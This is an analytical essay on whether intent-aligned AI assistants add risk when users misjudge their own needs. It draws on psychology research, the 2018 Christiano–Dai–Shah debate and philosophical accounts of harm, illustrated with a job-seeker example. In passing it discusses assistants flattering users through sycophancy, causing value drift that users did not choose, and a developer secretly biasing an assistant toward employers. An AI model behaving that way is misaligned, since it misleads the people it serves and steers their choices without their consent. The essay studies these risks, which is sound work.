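# The argument that AI assistants add no new risk when people do not know their own needs

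## What does it mean to need help without knowing what you need?

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. People use them for decisions as well as chores, and are often wrong about which decision would serve them. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might do harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether an assistant makes these mistakes more dangerous. Some argue that it does not, as long as it sincerely tries to do what its user wants, because people made the same mistakes long before assistants existed.

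Suppose a woman has two job offers. One pays a third more but means moving to a city where she knows nobody, and the other keeps her near her friends. She tells an AI assistant that money and prestige matter most to her and asks it to compare the offers. It gives her an honest and competent comparison that favours the better-paid job, and she takes it. Two years later she has the money, but she misses her friends far more than she expected and wishes she had stayed. The assistant gave her what she asked for. Yet she could have reached the same decision without it, by using a sheet of paper or talking to a brother who agreed with her priorities, as people had to do before AI assistants existed.

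Self-ignorance means not knowing, or being wrong about, what one needs, wants or will be glad to have chosen. It takes at least three forms, which psychologists have mostly studied separately. A person can mispredict how an outcome will make her feel. She can be wrong about the reasons for her preferences. Or she can have no settled preference until somebody offers her the choice, and so nothing to be right or wrong about before then. The job-seeker seems to have made a bad prediction, but she may instead have been wrong in thinking that prestige was her reason, or may have had no view on how much salary a friendship is worth until the assistant compared the two.

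### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own future feelings affective forecasting. In a classic study, *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the years after winning or being refused tenure, a permanent post. They compared the answers with the reported happiness of 67 people who had already been through the decision at the same college. The forecasters predicted an average of 3.42 for the first five years after a refusal, but people refused within the past five years reported 4.71. The forecasters also overestimated how happy they would be in the first five years after winning tenure, predicting 5.90 against a reported 5.24. Their predictions for years six to ten were about right for both outcomes. Gilbert and colleagues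 attributed much of the error about bad events to people not foreseeing that they will recover, usually by finding good reasons to think the loss was minor.

The recently refused group had only seven people, and the forecasters were not the people whose happiness the study measured. In another study in the same paper, the researchers avoided the second problem by questioning the same voters before and after the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of the losing candidate had predicted a happiness of 4.07 and reported 5.33 a month later, but the researchers reached only 25 voters for the second round.

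A more serious objection is that people misunderstand the question they are asked. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, found that most people take this to mean how they will feel when thinking about the event. The researchers later ask about general happiness without mentioning the event, so the two answers are about different things. People were accurate when they predicted and later reported their feelings about the event itself, both in an experiment with 394 students around the 2008 presidential election and in a second one on exam grades. A reply, *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), accused Levine and colleagues of omitting contrary studies from their review and miscoding some they included.

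Later work has reduced this disagreement by testing which features of a feeling people mispredict. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) followed 643 students through a midterm exam and 706 US citizens through the 2016 election. Participants forecast the strength of an emotion fairly well, but they were worse at forecasting how often they would feel it and how much the event would affect their overall mood. Their errors about mood grew over time.

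People predict their feelings better still over short stretches of ordinary life. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 people predict their feelings on a scale from 0 to 100 and then report them through a phone app. People overestimated the next day's pleasant feelings by two or three points. Their errors were larger for the week ahead. They expected unpleasant feelings of about 40 and remembered about 32 when the week was over, but the ratings they gave in the moment had averaged about 24.

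So people are better judges of their own future happiness than was once believed. But the job-seeker has to forecast her general mood over months and years, in circumstances she has never lived in, which is much harder than predicting how tomorrow will go. Most of the errors in these studies are overestimates, which suggests that she expected too much of the salary. People also make underestimates, which Lench and colleagues trace to features of a situation that a person did not picture beforehand and that become vivid once she is in it. An empty evening in a strange city could well be one.

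### Explaining one's own choices

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen pairs he used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%, and a generous count that included suspicions voiced afterwards reached no more than 26%. In the other trials, participants explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, and independent raters found these explanations as confident and detailed as those for real choices. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

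Participants in a choice-blindness experiment may notice that their choice has been swapped and say nothing, so their silence is poor evidence that they missed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer and were each shown the wrong picture eight times. They objected aloud to 56% of the swaps. When the experimenters afterwards explained the trick, participants correctly identified 84%, including most of those they had let pass, and their pupils had widened at swaps on which they made no comment. Several had assumed that the wrong picture was part of the experiment, or that they had pressed the wrong key. A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, gave a less clear result. Participants could later identify fewer than a third of the swaps they had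 let pass, although their pupils had widened even at swaps they never reported. The widening shows that something registered, but not that they knew about the swap.

People probably know more about their own choices than the 2005 experiment suggested, but this helps an assistant less than it might, because the assistant has only what the person tells it. Of the ten participants in the photograph experiment who never objected, eight admitted they had given reasons for pictures they had not picked. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) makes the same point about annotators, the people who compare AI-written answers so that developers can use the comparisons to train models. It repeated the swap with 50 annotators over 200 trials, and argues that an annotator who notices and keeps quiet leaves the same false record as one who never noticed. When the job-seeker says prestige matters most to her, she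 may be making up a reason on the spot, whatever she privately knows.

### Wants that take shape when someone asks

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked students to turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price, say whether they would pay that price for each of several products, and then name the most they would pay. Although the digits had no bearing on the products' value, students whose numbers fell in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Students still valued the products sensibly relative to one another, offering more for a keyboard than for a trackball and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They argued that people often have no price in mind, adopt one from whatever cue is available, and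 then stay consistent with it.

This result has held up less well than the others. Drew Fudenberg, David K. Levine and Zacharias Maniadis ran the same procedure on common goods and found very weak effects, and none when they asked about lotteries, according to the abstract that Collins reprints in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe research in which an arbitrary number, or anchor, reliably shifts people's numerical estimates in the classic tasks but has inconsistent effects on their stated preferences. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies of the prices at which people will buy or sell. They found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported, and having real money at stake made no discernible difference. A much larger review, *Fifty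 Years of Anchoring Effects*, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, which is large, but it covers anchored judgments of every kind, so it provides little evidence about preferences in particular.

The evidence still supports only a modest claim, that people partly make up the price they will pay for an unfamiliar object when they are asked. Experiments with keyboards and wine cannot show how far this is also true of a choice between two ways of living. If it is, an assistant faces a different sort of problem. Better information can correct a bad forecast, but when a want is still unformed, whoever frames the question influences the answer.

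### What an assistant can aim at

An assistant helping someone who does not know what she needs must choose what to aim for, and "what the user wants" could mean several things. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six possible aims: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests or well-being, and values, meaning what the assistant morally ought to do.

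In the job case, her instruction, intention, behaviour, informed preferences and interests can all differ. The instruction is to compare two offers on pay and prestige, and an assistant that followed it literally might list two gross salaries and stop. She intends to end up with the job that leaves her better off in money and standing, so an assistant that understood this would allow for rent and tax in the new city without being told. Her past behaviour might suggest other priorities, if she has turned down overtime for years to have dinner with friends. But Gabriel warns against reading too much into behaviour, because people choose things that harm them, for reasons that include ignorance and addiction, and people who have had little learn to want little. What she would want if informed depends on facts she lacks, such as how evenings without those friends will feel. Her interests are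 what is in fact good for her, and Gabriel's examples of such goods include health, security, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. Even with full information, she might not prefer what is good for her, since a person can know exactly how a choice will harm her and want it anyway.

The assistant in the example therefore succeeded in understanding what she intended, down to the tax, but failed her by helping her into a life that was worse for her. Gabriel anticipates this when he writes that intentions, "even if clearly expressed, may be faulty."

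An intent-aligned assistant is an AI that tries to do what its user wants. It can misjudge what that is and give bad advice while still being intent-aligned. The definition also doesn't specify whether "wants" means what the user currently wants or what she would want if she were better informed. An assistant that aimed at her informed preferences would have asked the job-seeker about her friends before recommending anything. But it would still have had to guess those preferences from what she said and did, which may not reveal needs she doesn't know she has.

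A corrigible assistant is open to correction. It keeps the user informed and in control, and it does not resist changes to itself. If the job-seeker had second thoughts, such an assistant would show her the assumptions behind its comparison and redo it with different ones, but it would not necessarily prompt her to have second thoughts.

### Baseline and added risk

None of this shows that the assistant did any damage. For that one needs a baseline, the situation with which one compares the use of an assistant. The usual choice is the unaided choice, meaning the decision that the same person would have made without an AI assistant, although a human adviser or a more cautious assistant could fill the same place. The added risk is then a subtraction:

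added risk = expected harm with the assistant − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wrong job would reduce the job-seeker's well-being by 10 units and that on her own she has a 40% chance of choosing it. Her expected harm without help is 4. If the assistant only tidies up her reasoning and the chance stays at 40%, the added risk is zero, though her expected harm is still 4. If it asks about her friends and the chance drops to 30%, the added risk is −1. If it talks her out of a doubt that would have kept her from taking the wrong job and the chance rises to 50%, the added risk is +1.

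The researchers Paul Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed in 2018 over the baseline argument, which subtracts the harm people would suffer without an AI from the harm they suffer with one. According to the argument, people are ignorant of their own needs either way, so an assistant that sincerely tries to do what its user wants adds no risk from that ignorance.

Critics name four features of AI assistants that could weaken the comparison. The first is speed, since an assistant may carry out a mistaken plan before its user has time to notice the mistake. The second is persuasive influence. An assistant may confirm an error through sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, or it may cause value drift, a change in what a person values that the person did not choose and might not endorse. The third is scale, because a single system can affect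 the decisions of millions of people. The fourth is correlated advice. People who consult the same model may make correlated errors, mistakes that many people make because of a shared cause, whereas people left to themselves would have made different mistakes.

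## How does the argument run, and who has defended it?

The baseline argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People already choose without knowing what they need, and did so before they had assistants.
2. An intent-aligned assistant aims at what its user wants, which includes how she wants it to help her.
3. The user can question the assistant, correct it or ignore it.
4. So self-ignorance costs her no more with the assistant than without it.

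The argument concludes only that the assistant adds no new risk. Someone who accepts it can admit that the job-seeker will be lonely in the new city and that a wiser adviser would have talked her out of going, and still hold that the assistant did her no harm.

The premises do not quite lead to the conclusion. People misjudge their needs with or without an assistant, but those misjudgments may not do equal damage in both cases. An assistant may also fail to give its user what they want, even when it tries to. Completing the argument requires examining the decisions that the assistant changes.

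Take 100 people in the job-seeker's position and keep the invented figures from before, so that 40 of them would choose the wrong job on their own and each would lose 10 units of well-being by it. Most of them hear the assistant's advice and do what they would have done anyway. Suppose that it moves 12 people from the wrong job to the right one and 8 people from the right job to the wrong one. Then 36 end up in the wrong job, the expected harm per person falls from 4 to 3.6, and the added risk is −0.4. If it moves 8 people to the right job and 12 to the wrong one, the added risk is +0.4. In general:

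added risk = (chance of a change for the worse − chance of a change for the better) × harm of a wrong choice

The assistant can therefore spoil some people's decisions without adding risk overall, as long as it rescues at least as many. The first premise proves little by itself, because the 40 people who would have chosen wrongly without the assistant do not appear in the formula. Their number only limits how many people the assistant could rescue. Whether it rescues more people than it misleads depends on what it aims at and on whether people can resist it when it is wrong.

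### The case for each premise

The premise that people already make choices without understanding themselves is the easiest to defend, since people mispredicted their feelings and misexplained their choices in experiments without AI. A more ambitious defence is that nobody's wants were ever entirely their own. John Danaher argues in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018) that cultural and historical forces outside our control have always shaped our beliefs and preferences. Somebody also has to arrange the options we choose from, as a canteen manager does by putting the healthy food at eye level, and no arrangement is neutral. If Danaher is right, an assistant can't spoil people's pure, unaided judgment, because they never had it.

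The premise about the assistant's aim is stronger when "what its user wants" is read broadly. Christiano's definition of alignment is broad enough to cover how the assistant finds out what the user wants. Before it buys her apples, it should weigh how much the choice matters to her, how sure it is that she does not prefer oranges and how much a question would annoy her. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, took a similar view in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong. As Shah understands corrigibility, the AI wants to help people, knows that it could be wrong about what they value, and knows that letting them understand its true reasoning is a good way to help them.

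This broad reading matters because people often know how they want to be helped even when they do not know what they need. Christiano, commenting on the same post, imagined being asked whether he wanted his AI to make him value something without his knowledge. He wrote that he would say no, however pleasant the conversation, and he can give that answer without predicting his future feelings. Similarly, a job-seeker who is wrong about what her evenings in a new city would be like can still know that she wants to hear the case against her favourite job before she signs anything. If she tells the assistant this, or it guesses correctly, it will raise objections she might not have thought of alone, and some people in her position will change their minds for the better.

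The user's power to question, correct or ignore the assistant is a safeguard for when it guesses wrongly. If she could ignore its advice without losing anything, and could always tell good advice from bad, the assistant would add no new risk, because she would only change her mind for the better. Christiano described how he might question an AI, starting with what it was trying to achieve in the conversation. If it said it was trying to get him to believe something, he would tell it not to influence his beliefs in ways he does not endorse, and it would change its behaviour. If it gave a misleading answer, further questions would probably reveal an inconsistency, unless it had told many lies that supported one another, and an AI that did that would plainly not be corrigible. Danaher adds that nobody has to use an assistant, and that people have an authority about their own lives which no adviser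 can override. They may be bad at predicting whether an option will make them happy, but nobody else is in a better position to judge whether it has.

That is a good safeguard for choosing a film, but the job-seeker reaches her authoritative verdict only after two years in the wrong city. Christiano's questions are a way to expose a bad motive, and her assistant doesn't have one. It shares her assumption that prestige matters most to her, so she could read every step of its comparison and find nothing to correct.

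So the argument depends most on the premise about the assistant's aim. A user can correct mistakes she notices, but self-ignorance mostly produces mistakes she doesn't notice, so she has to rely on the assistant to go about helping her in the right way.

### What Christiano defended

Christiano came closest to the baseline argument in April 2018, in the comments under Armstrong's post. Armstrong had argued that an AI making powerful, long-term decisions could not be corrigible in any strong sense without first working out what people truly value, and that corrigibility would add little once it had done so. Dai took up Armstrong's question of whether the AI should answer to the user as she was at the start or as she is now, after it may have changed her mind. Christiano chose the current user. He accepted that the AI, the user herself or anything else in the world could then change her values.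 He wanted the AI to influence them in the way the user wants, "so that we aren't at a disadvantage relative to normal reflection."

Christiano did not define normal reflection, but he presumably meant the thinking that people do about their values without an AI. His standard is therefore a comparison with a baseline, but it covers only how people come to change their values, while the baseline argument covers any decision, including which job to take. He also meant the standard as a goal for the AI he hoped researchers would build, and he did not predict that assistants in general would meet it.

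Christiano was more explicit about moral error. Dai had suggested that an honest AI with a biased understanding of moral philosophy might convince its user of something wrong. Christiano replied that people who must answer a moral question in the short term may get it wrong whether they deliberate alone or with an AI's help, and that he was not hoping for an AI that would eliminate this possibility. The AI could at least share its user's caution about irreversible commitments.

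This is hard to dispute, but it is weaker than the conclusion of the baseline argument, because a mistake can be possible either way and still be more likely one way than the other. Mistakes are possible in every version of the job-seeker example, and whether the added risk is −0.4 or +0.4 depends entirely on how many of the 100 people make them.

Christiano also conceded that people might be at a separate disadvantage if the AI is relatively better at some kinds of thinking than at others. He later described the general problem as one of feedback, since an AI's advantage over people may be greater on tasks where one quickly learns whether an answer was right. He considered moral and philosophical competence related to this problem, and knowing what one needs seems to be another case of it. An assistant can check a salary, a tax rate or a rent within seconds, but it may take months for anyone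 to find out whether the job-seeker is lonely.

An assistant of this kind might give her an exact figure for the money and a vague remark about friends, because that is the best it can do on each. Without it, she would have been vague about both. If the exact figure impresses her more than the remark does, the assistant has pushed her towards the better-paid job. Yet it had no bad motive and told her nothing false, and she could have questioned it at length without finding a fault. The three premises can therefore all be true while the assistant makes her decision worse. Only evidence about real users could settle how often this happens and whether it outweighs the good that the same assistant does by getting the tax right.

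Christiano thought separate work should deal with the imbalance. Dai did not object, as long as the people making strategic decisions about AI safety were aware of it. But he denied that he was asking for the impossible. He wrote that he only wanted an AI as competent in morality and philosophy as in science, technology and persuasion, not an infallible one.

By the end, Dai and Christiano agreed on quite a lot. Dai listed three questions that a corrigible AI would leave open, which were how to protect people against value drift that AI causes, what an AI should do when a user has little idea how she wants it to influence her values, and how to make it competent at helping with moral questions. Christiano agreed with all of this and thought the problems were worth listing, but he considered them significantly lower priorities than alignment and corrigibility. He expected that he and Dai would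 still recommend different things in practice because they disagreed about how large the various problems are. His acceptance of the list suggests he thought that even an aligned assistant could add some risk.

### Comparisons with other influences

People who think the worry about assistants is overstated often reply that other things have the same effects. Christiano asked Dai whether value drift from AI was much more serious than drift from other technology. Dai doubted that any other technology would have a comparable effect, because he expected superintelligent AIs to eventually mediate most or all interactions between people. Christiano replied that the effect would be large but not obviously unusually disruptive, because an aligned AI would at least be trying to minimise it, though perhaps imperfectly. Giving what he called a random example, he said it was plausible that social changes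 over the last few centuries, such as new kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker connections to family and lower religiosity, had done more than AI will to change people's values in ways they did not endorse.

Even if Christiano is right about the size of these effects, the comparison with compulsory schooling supports the baseline argument less than it appears to. An assistant's user has already been to school, so whatever influence the assistant has is added to the influence of schooling. To show that the added risk is zero, one would need to find an older influence that the assistant displaces, such as the brother who agreed with the job-seeker's priorities and whom she no longer rings. Christiano himself thought that people today still have the option of letting their values change in the way they would most endorse, and that they lose some of that option whenever their values drift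 in any other way, whatever the cause.

In a separate exchange, Shah and Dai discussed whether AIs that are aligned with their users might still corrupt human values, for example by giving people more power than their moral development had prepared them for. Dai pointed out that such an AI would not stop its user from using it to manipulate somebody else. Shah answered that all of these problems would also apply to a technology that made humans smarter. It seemed easiest to him to address them at that level rather than build an AI that corrects for a problem when its operator does not want it to.

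Dai objected that smarter humans would probably speed up every kind of progress about equally, whereas AI was more likely to speed up technology and leave moral and philosophical progress behind. Shah agreed. He had meant that the problems come from progress in general and are not specific to AI, and he added that "they are just exacerbated by AI." By the definition of added risk, AI adds to any problem it exacerbates. Shah was using the comparison for another purpose, as what he called a weak reason to expect solutions from outside AI. Dai replied that he could not see why it was a reason at all.

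Danaher comes closest to defending the argument in print. He argues that our preferences were never of our own making, and that the widespread use of AI assistants "changes nothing about these basic facts". He adds that it may even help by making an excess of options manageable. Anyone who thinks assistants pose a special threat must therefore show that they differ radically from earlier influences, either in who is behind the influence or in how it works.

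Danaher acknowledges that a few large companies make most assistants and have a profit motive. But he points out that the Church had a pervasive and restrictive influence on ordinary Europeans for centuries, and that when power is concentrated in well-known firms, the public at least knows whom to hold responsible. As for how the influence works, the legal scholar Karen Yeung has described "hypernudging", in which software constantly adjusts the options it presents based on what it has learned about a person. Danaher agrees that this is worth taking seriously, but thinks it differs from ordinary nudging only in degree.

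However, a difference of degree is enough to add risk. If an ordinary nudge changes one decision in a hundred for the worse and a hypernudge changes five, the hypernudge adds risk even though both work on the same principle. Danaher asks whether assistants are a special threat to autonomy, a person's capacity to choose for herself, and his test of radical difference suits that question. It is too demanding a test for whether assistants leave people any worse off.

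Danaher also does not claim that AI assistants are harmless. He gives no simple yes or no on autonomy, and he thinks some regulation is necessary to deal with manipulation. He also rejects a popular argument for dismissing worries about new technology. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will weaken people's memories and make them seem wise when they are not, and people often quote this to make today's critics of technology look foolish. Danaher answers that assistants may not change thinking in the way that writing did, and that Socrates looks foolish only because we know how writing turned out. His examples were Siri, Google Assistant and Cortana, which helped with tasks such as searching and scheduling, so his optimism was about much simpler systems than the ones people consult now.

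Danaher also compares handing a task to a machine with acting out of habit. People do a great deal by habit, without conscious thought, and few of them object to it. He suggests that anyone who objects to automation because it bypasses conscious intention ought to find habits just as troubling. In *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, William Bauer and Veljko Dubljević (2019) argue that the two are not equivalent, because a large amount of habit is essential to our sense of autonomy and automation by a device is not. Their conclusion is about autonomy too, but a similar caution applies to the baseline argument. An assistant may resemble something harmless in one respect, such as sparing its user a conscious decision, but differ from it in the respect that determines how much harm it does.

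### When users do not know how they want help

Dai's most general objection concerns the premise about the assistant's aim. A user may have at most a very vague idea of how she wants an AI to influence her values. The outcome then depends largely on what the AI tends to do in such cases, and Dai thought this outcome might be very different from what she would have reached through normal reflection. He was writing about values, but the same could happen with an ordinary decision.

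Suppose the job-seeker had asked the assistant only to help her choose. One assistant might draw up a table of salaries, rents and promotion prospects. Another might ask her to describe an ordinary Tuesday evening in each city. Both responses are sincere attempts to do what she wants, and she would have been content with either, since she has never thought about how to choose a job. But the table draws her attention to the money, while the question reminds her of her friends. Her decision may therefore depend on which assistant she uses, and on habits its developers gave it, perhaps unintentionally.

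The premise still holds for both assistants, because each aims at what she wants, to the extent that she wants anything. But her wishes no longer determine what the assistant does. Two equally well-aligned assistants can send her to different cities, so their alignment cannot guarantee that she ends up no worse off.

A defender might say that the assistant should ask her how she wants to proceed, and sometimes that will work. But somebody who has no view may form one from the way the assistant phrases the question, so the assistant's tendencies would still shape that view. Christiano also accepts that an aligned AI can make mistakes about when to ask, for example by failing to understand that an interruption would be welcome.

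One could also appeal to what the job-seeker would want on reflection. In his discussions with Dai, Christiano explained that he used what a user "wants" to mean a hard-to-define idealisation, rather than whatever the user thinks at the moment. On this reading, she may well want the question about Tuesday, because she would choose it if she thought it over. This supplies the missing preference in principle, but the assistant still has to guess what she would say, and where it has little evidence, its guess will reflect its own tendencies.

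A better reply is that unaided choice has the same gap. The job-seeker would not have had a considered method on her own either. She might have made a table because she had seen a colleague make one, or thought of her friends because one of them phoned that afternoon. Dai wrote that the result might be very different from that of normal reflection, but a different result is not always worse. An assistant that moves 10 of the 100 job-seekers to the right job and 10 to the wrong one has changed 20 decisions and added no risk. A critic who claims that the assistant does add risk needs evidence that its tendencies are worse than the chance influences they replace.

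Dai's objection therefore limits the premise without refuting it. If a user has definite wishes about how the assistant should help her, an assistant that respects them gives her some protection even if she is wrong about what she needs. Without such wishes, the defender also needs evidence about whether the assistant's habits are better or worse than chance and the advice of relatives, because this does not follow from a definition of intent alignment. The people who know least about what they need may often have the vaguest ideas about how to get help, which would weaken the argument.

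Whether the assistant acts at all matters here. Shah was very pessimistic that an AI would, on its own initiative, help its operators work out how to reason about values if they did not agree that the problem needed solving. That might be a great loss, but it is consistent with the baseline argument, since an AI that leaves people confused has not added to their confusion. But an assistant asked for advice must choose a starting point unless it refuses, and a user with no view of her own is likely to follow its lead.

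Dai's objection is more serious for values, which were his subject, than for jobs. After two years the job-seeker can look back and say she chose wrongly, and with enough people like her one could count the changes for the better and for the worse. A person whose values have shifted will judge by her new values and may well approve of the result. The only sign that something went wrong might be that she would have reached a different view by thinking it through without the assistant.

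## Compared with what?

The examples so far compared the job-seeker's decision with the one she would have made alone. A different comparison can change whether the same assistant adds or reduces risk. Suppose, with new invented figures, that she has a 20% chance of taking the wrong job if she decides alone, 15% if she consults the assistant, and 12% if she consults a friend who knows her well and has worked in both cities. The wrong job still lowers her well-being by 10 units, so her expected harm is 2 alone, 1.5 with the assistant and 1.2 with the friend. The assistant's added risk is therefore −0.5 if she would otherwise have decided alone, but +0.3 if she would otherwise have consulted the friend.

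### Five baselines

The easiest baseline to observe is her situation before she asked. Suppose her old job gave her 50 units of well-being, the wrong offer would give her 55, and the right one 65. An assistant that steers her into the wrong job still leaves her better off than before, so by this standard it did no harm. If she had been at 70 and her old employer was closing down, even the right job would leave her worse off than before, although the assistant had nothing to do with the closure. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a historical baseline within a causal account, on which an event harms a person only if it causes her to be worse off. The causal condition explains why the assistant did not harm her in the closure case, but it is less clear that the account can explain how steering her to the wrong offer harmed her, since that job was better than her old one.

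What she would have decided alone, the argument's usual baseline, is a better guide to the assistant's effect, because the closure is then the same on both sides of the comparison. But it is only informative about people who really would have decided alone, and many would have asked a friend, paid a careers adviser or used a search engine. If a share *p* of the assistant's users would have asked a friend as good as hers, and the rest nobody, their average chance of a wrong choice without it is

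12% × *p* + 20% × (1 − *p*)

which equals 15% when *p* is 62.5%. So the assistant adds risk on average if more than five in eight of its users gave up a knowledgeable friend for it. A careers adviser might do better still, but that matters only for people who would have paid for one.

A world where nobody has an assistant is different again, because other people's habits change too. If three in four people in that world ask a knowledgeable friend, the average chance of a wrong choice is 14%, slightly lower than with the assistant. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a baseline of this kind for AI agents in general. Their "baseline value" is the expected value of what happens from the present state of the world if nobody deploys the agent, and they count anything below it as detrimental.

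Wei Dai had to choose between two such worlds when he warned that AI could leave philosophical progress behind, and he chose the world with no AI. He noted that an aligned AI could push progress in a bad direction relative to that world and still in a good direction relative to a world with only unaligned AI. The same could be true of the job-seeker's assistant. If its only competitor is a flattering program that would raise her chance of a wrong choice to 25%, the sincere assistant lowers her expected harm by one unit, but she might have done better if nobody had built either.

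One could also compare the assistant with the best possible one, which might reduce her chance of a wrong choice to 5%. Marklund and colleagues point out that theorists often measure performance this way, and that such results cannot distinguish helpful systems from harmful ones, since an agent can be far from optimal and still do good. This baseline measures a missed benefit, and whether designers owe people that benefit is a separate question.

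| Baseline | Chance of a wrong choice in the baseline | Added risk of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Her situation before asking | She has not chosen yet | Depends on her old job |
| Deciding alone | 20% | −0.5 |
| Asking the friend | 12% | +0.3 |
| A world without assistants | 14% | +0.1 |
| The best possible assistant | 5% | +1.0 |

### Three meanings of "no new risk"

Even people who agree on a baseline can mean different things by "no new risk". They may mean that the assistant introduces no new kind of mistake, that it causes no more harm in total, or that it makes nobody worse off. Suppose that, of 100 people in the job-seeker's position, 20 would choose the wrong job alone and 15 would do so with the assistant. Nine would choose wrongly either way. The assistant therefore helps 11 people avoid a wrong choice, but leads 6 who would have chosen well alone to choose wrongly. The other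 74 would choose well in both cases.

Total harm falls from 200 units to 150, but six people are each 10 units worse off than they would have been. These six may have made a familiar mistake, such as underrating their friends, so the assistant may have introduced no new kind of error. That is a weak defence, because it would also apply to an assistant that doubled the number of people who underrate their friends. Christiano's point that people can get moral questions wrong with or without an AI supports only the claim about kinds of mistake. A new kind of mistake also does not always mean more harm. An assistant that occasionally invents a pension scheme makes an error the job-seeker would not have made with a sheet of paper, but it could still do more good than harm.

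No adviser, including the friend, meets the standard of making nobody worse off, because anyone who changes many decisions will change some for the worse. And if nothing distinguishes the six people beforehand, each of the 100 goes from a 20% chance of a wrong choice to a 15% chance, which is an improvement for all of them.

But suppose that 70 of the 100 users have some idea of how they want to be helped and 30 have none. Without the assistant, 12 of the 70 and 8 of the 30 choose wrongly. With it, 4 of the 70 and 11 of the 30 do. The total still falls from 20 to 15, yet the assistant has made things worse for the group that knows least about what it needs. Since the baseline argument is about the harm people suffer from not knowing their own needs, an average over all users could make the argument look sound when it fails for the people it is about.

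Total harm also depends on how bad each mistake is. If the six who went astray lost 20 units each, because the assistant gave them the confidence to sell their homes before moving, the total would rise to 210 units even though fewer people chose wrongly.

In practice nobody could count the nine, the 11 and the six, because each person decides either with the assistant or without it. A trial that assigned people to one condition or the other would show only that 20% chose wrongly alone and 15% with help. If *b* is the number out of every 100 who would choose wrongly either way, the assistant rescues 20 − *b* people and misleads 15 − *b*. Since *b* could be anything from 0 to 15, the assistant might rescue 20 people and mislead 15, or rescue five and mislead nobody. A good trial can therefore show that an assistant reduces mistakes without showing how many people it misled.

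### When does advice harm someone?

The baseline argument resembles the counterfactual comparative account, the dominant view of harm in philosophy. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) formulates the account as holding that an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she would have been better off in the closest possible world where it did not occur, meaning the one most like the actual world. On this account, the assistant harms the six, benefits the 11, and neither harms nor benefits the nine who choose wrongly with or without it.

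The verdict on the nine has a problem that philosophers call pre-emption. Ben Bradley imagines that Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Batman would have died anyway, so the heart attack did not leave him worse off, but it seems absurd to deny that it harmed him. Similarly, the assistant might talk one of the nine into the wrong job an hour before her brother would have.

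Hanna defends the account by separating overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits her overall. The heart attack is pro tanto harmful because it belongs to a group of events, including the cannonball, that together deprived Batman of his future. This seems a reasonable way to think about bad advice too. An operation's invasiveness is a reason to develop a gentler one, even for patients who are right to have the current one. Similarly, the nine lose nothing overall by using the assistant, but its bad advice to them is still a reason to improve it.

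A case from Alastair Norcross shows how the account can excuse too much. An angry man chokes a philosopher, but would have dismembered him if he had not learnt anger management techniques. On this account, the choking benefits the philosopher because he would otherwise have been dismembered. Hanna answers that when an attacker acts freely, we should compare the outcome with how the victim would have fared if the attacker had not tried to hurt him at all. By the same reasoning, a developer that secretly tuned its assistant to favour paying employers could not defend itself by saying that it had considered a stronger bias. Such an assistant would not be intent-aligned, but the principle still limits which baselines a developer may choose for itself.

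Omissions raise a different difficulty. In another of Bradley's cases, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman only failed to benefit him. Hanna accepts that Robin suffers a small harm, but denies that the account counts every failure to help as a harm. Whether Batman's failure counts depends on whether he would have handed over the clubs if he had not changed his mind.

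Suppose the assistant used to ask job-seekers about their friends, and an update meant to shorten its answers removed the question. A user of the new version loses nothing compared with deciding alone, because she would not have been asked the question then either. But without the update she would have been asked, so she may well be worse off than she would have been with the old version. A developer that reports only the comparison with deciding alone could keep making its product worse without appearing to harm anyone.

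There may also be no fact about what a person would have decided alone. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. Peet and Pitcovski argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (2022) that if physical processes are as chancy as the best theories suggest, the standard treatment of counterfactuals makes the value of any event for a person wildly indeterminate, unless we can ignore untypical outcomes. The job-seeker's unaided choice, for example, might have depended on whether a friend phoned that afternoon. This makes it much harder to say that the assistant harmed her in particular. It matters less for the baseline argument, which can be about chances, because a 20% chance can be a fact about her even if there is no fact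 about what she would have done.

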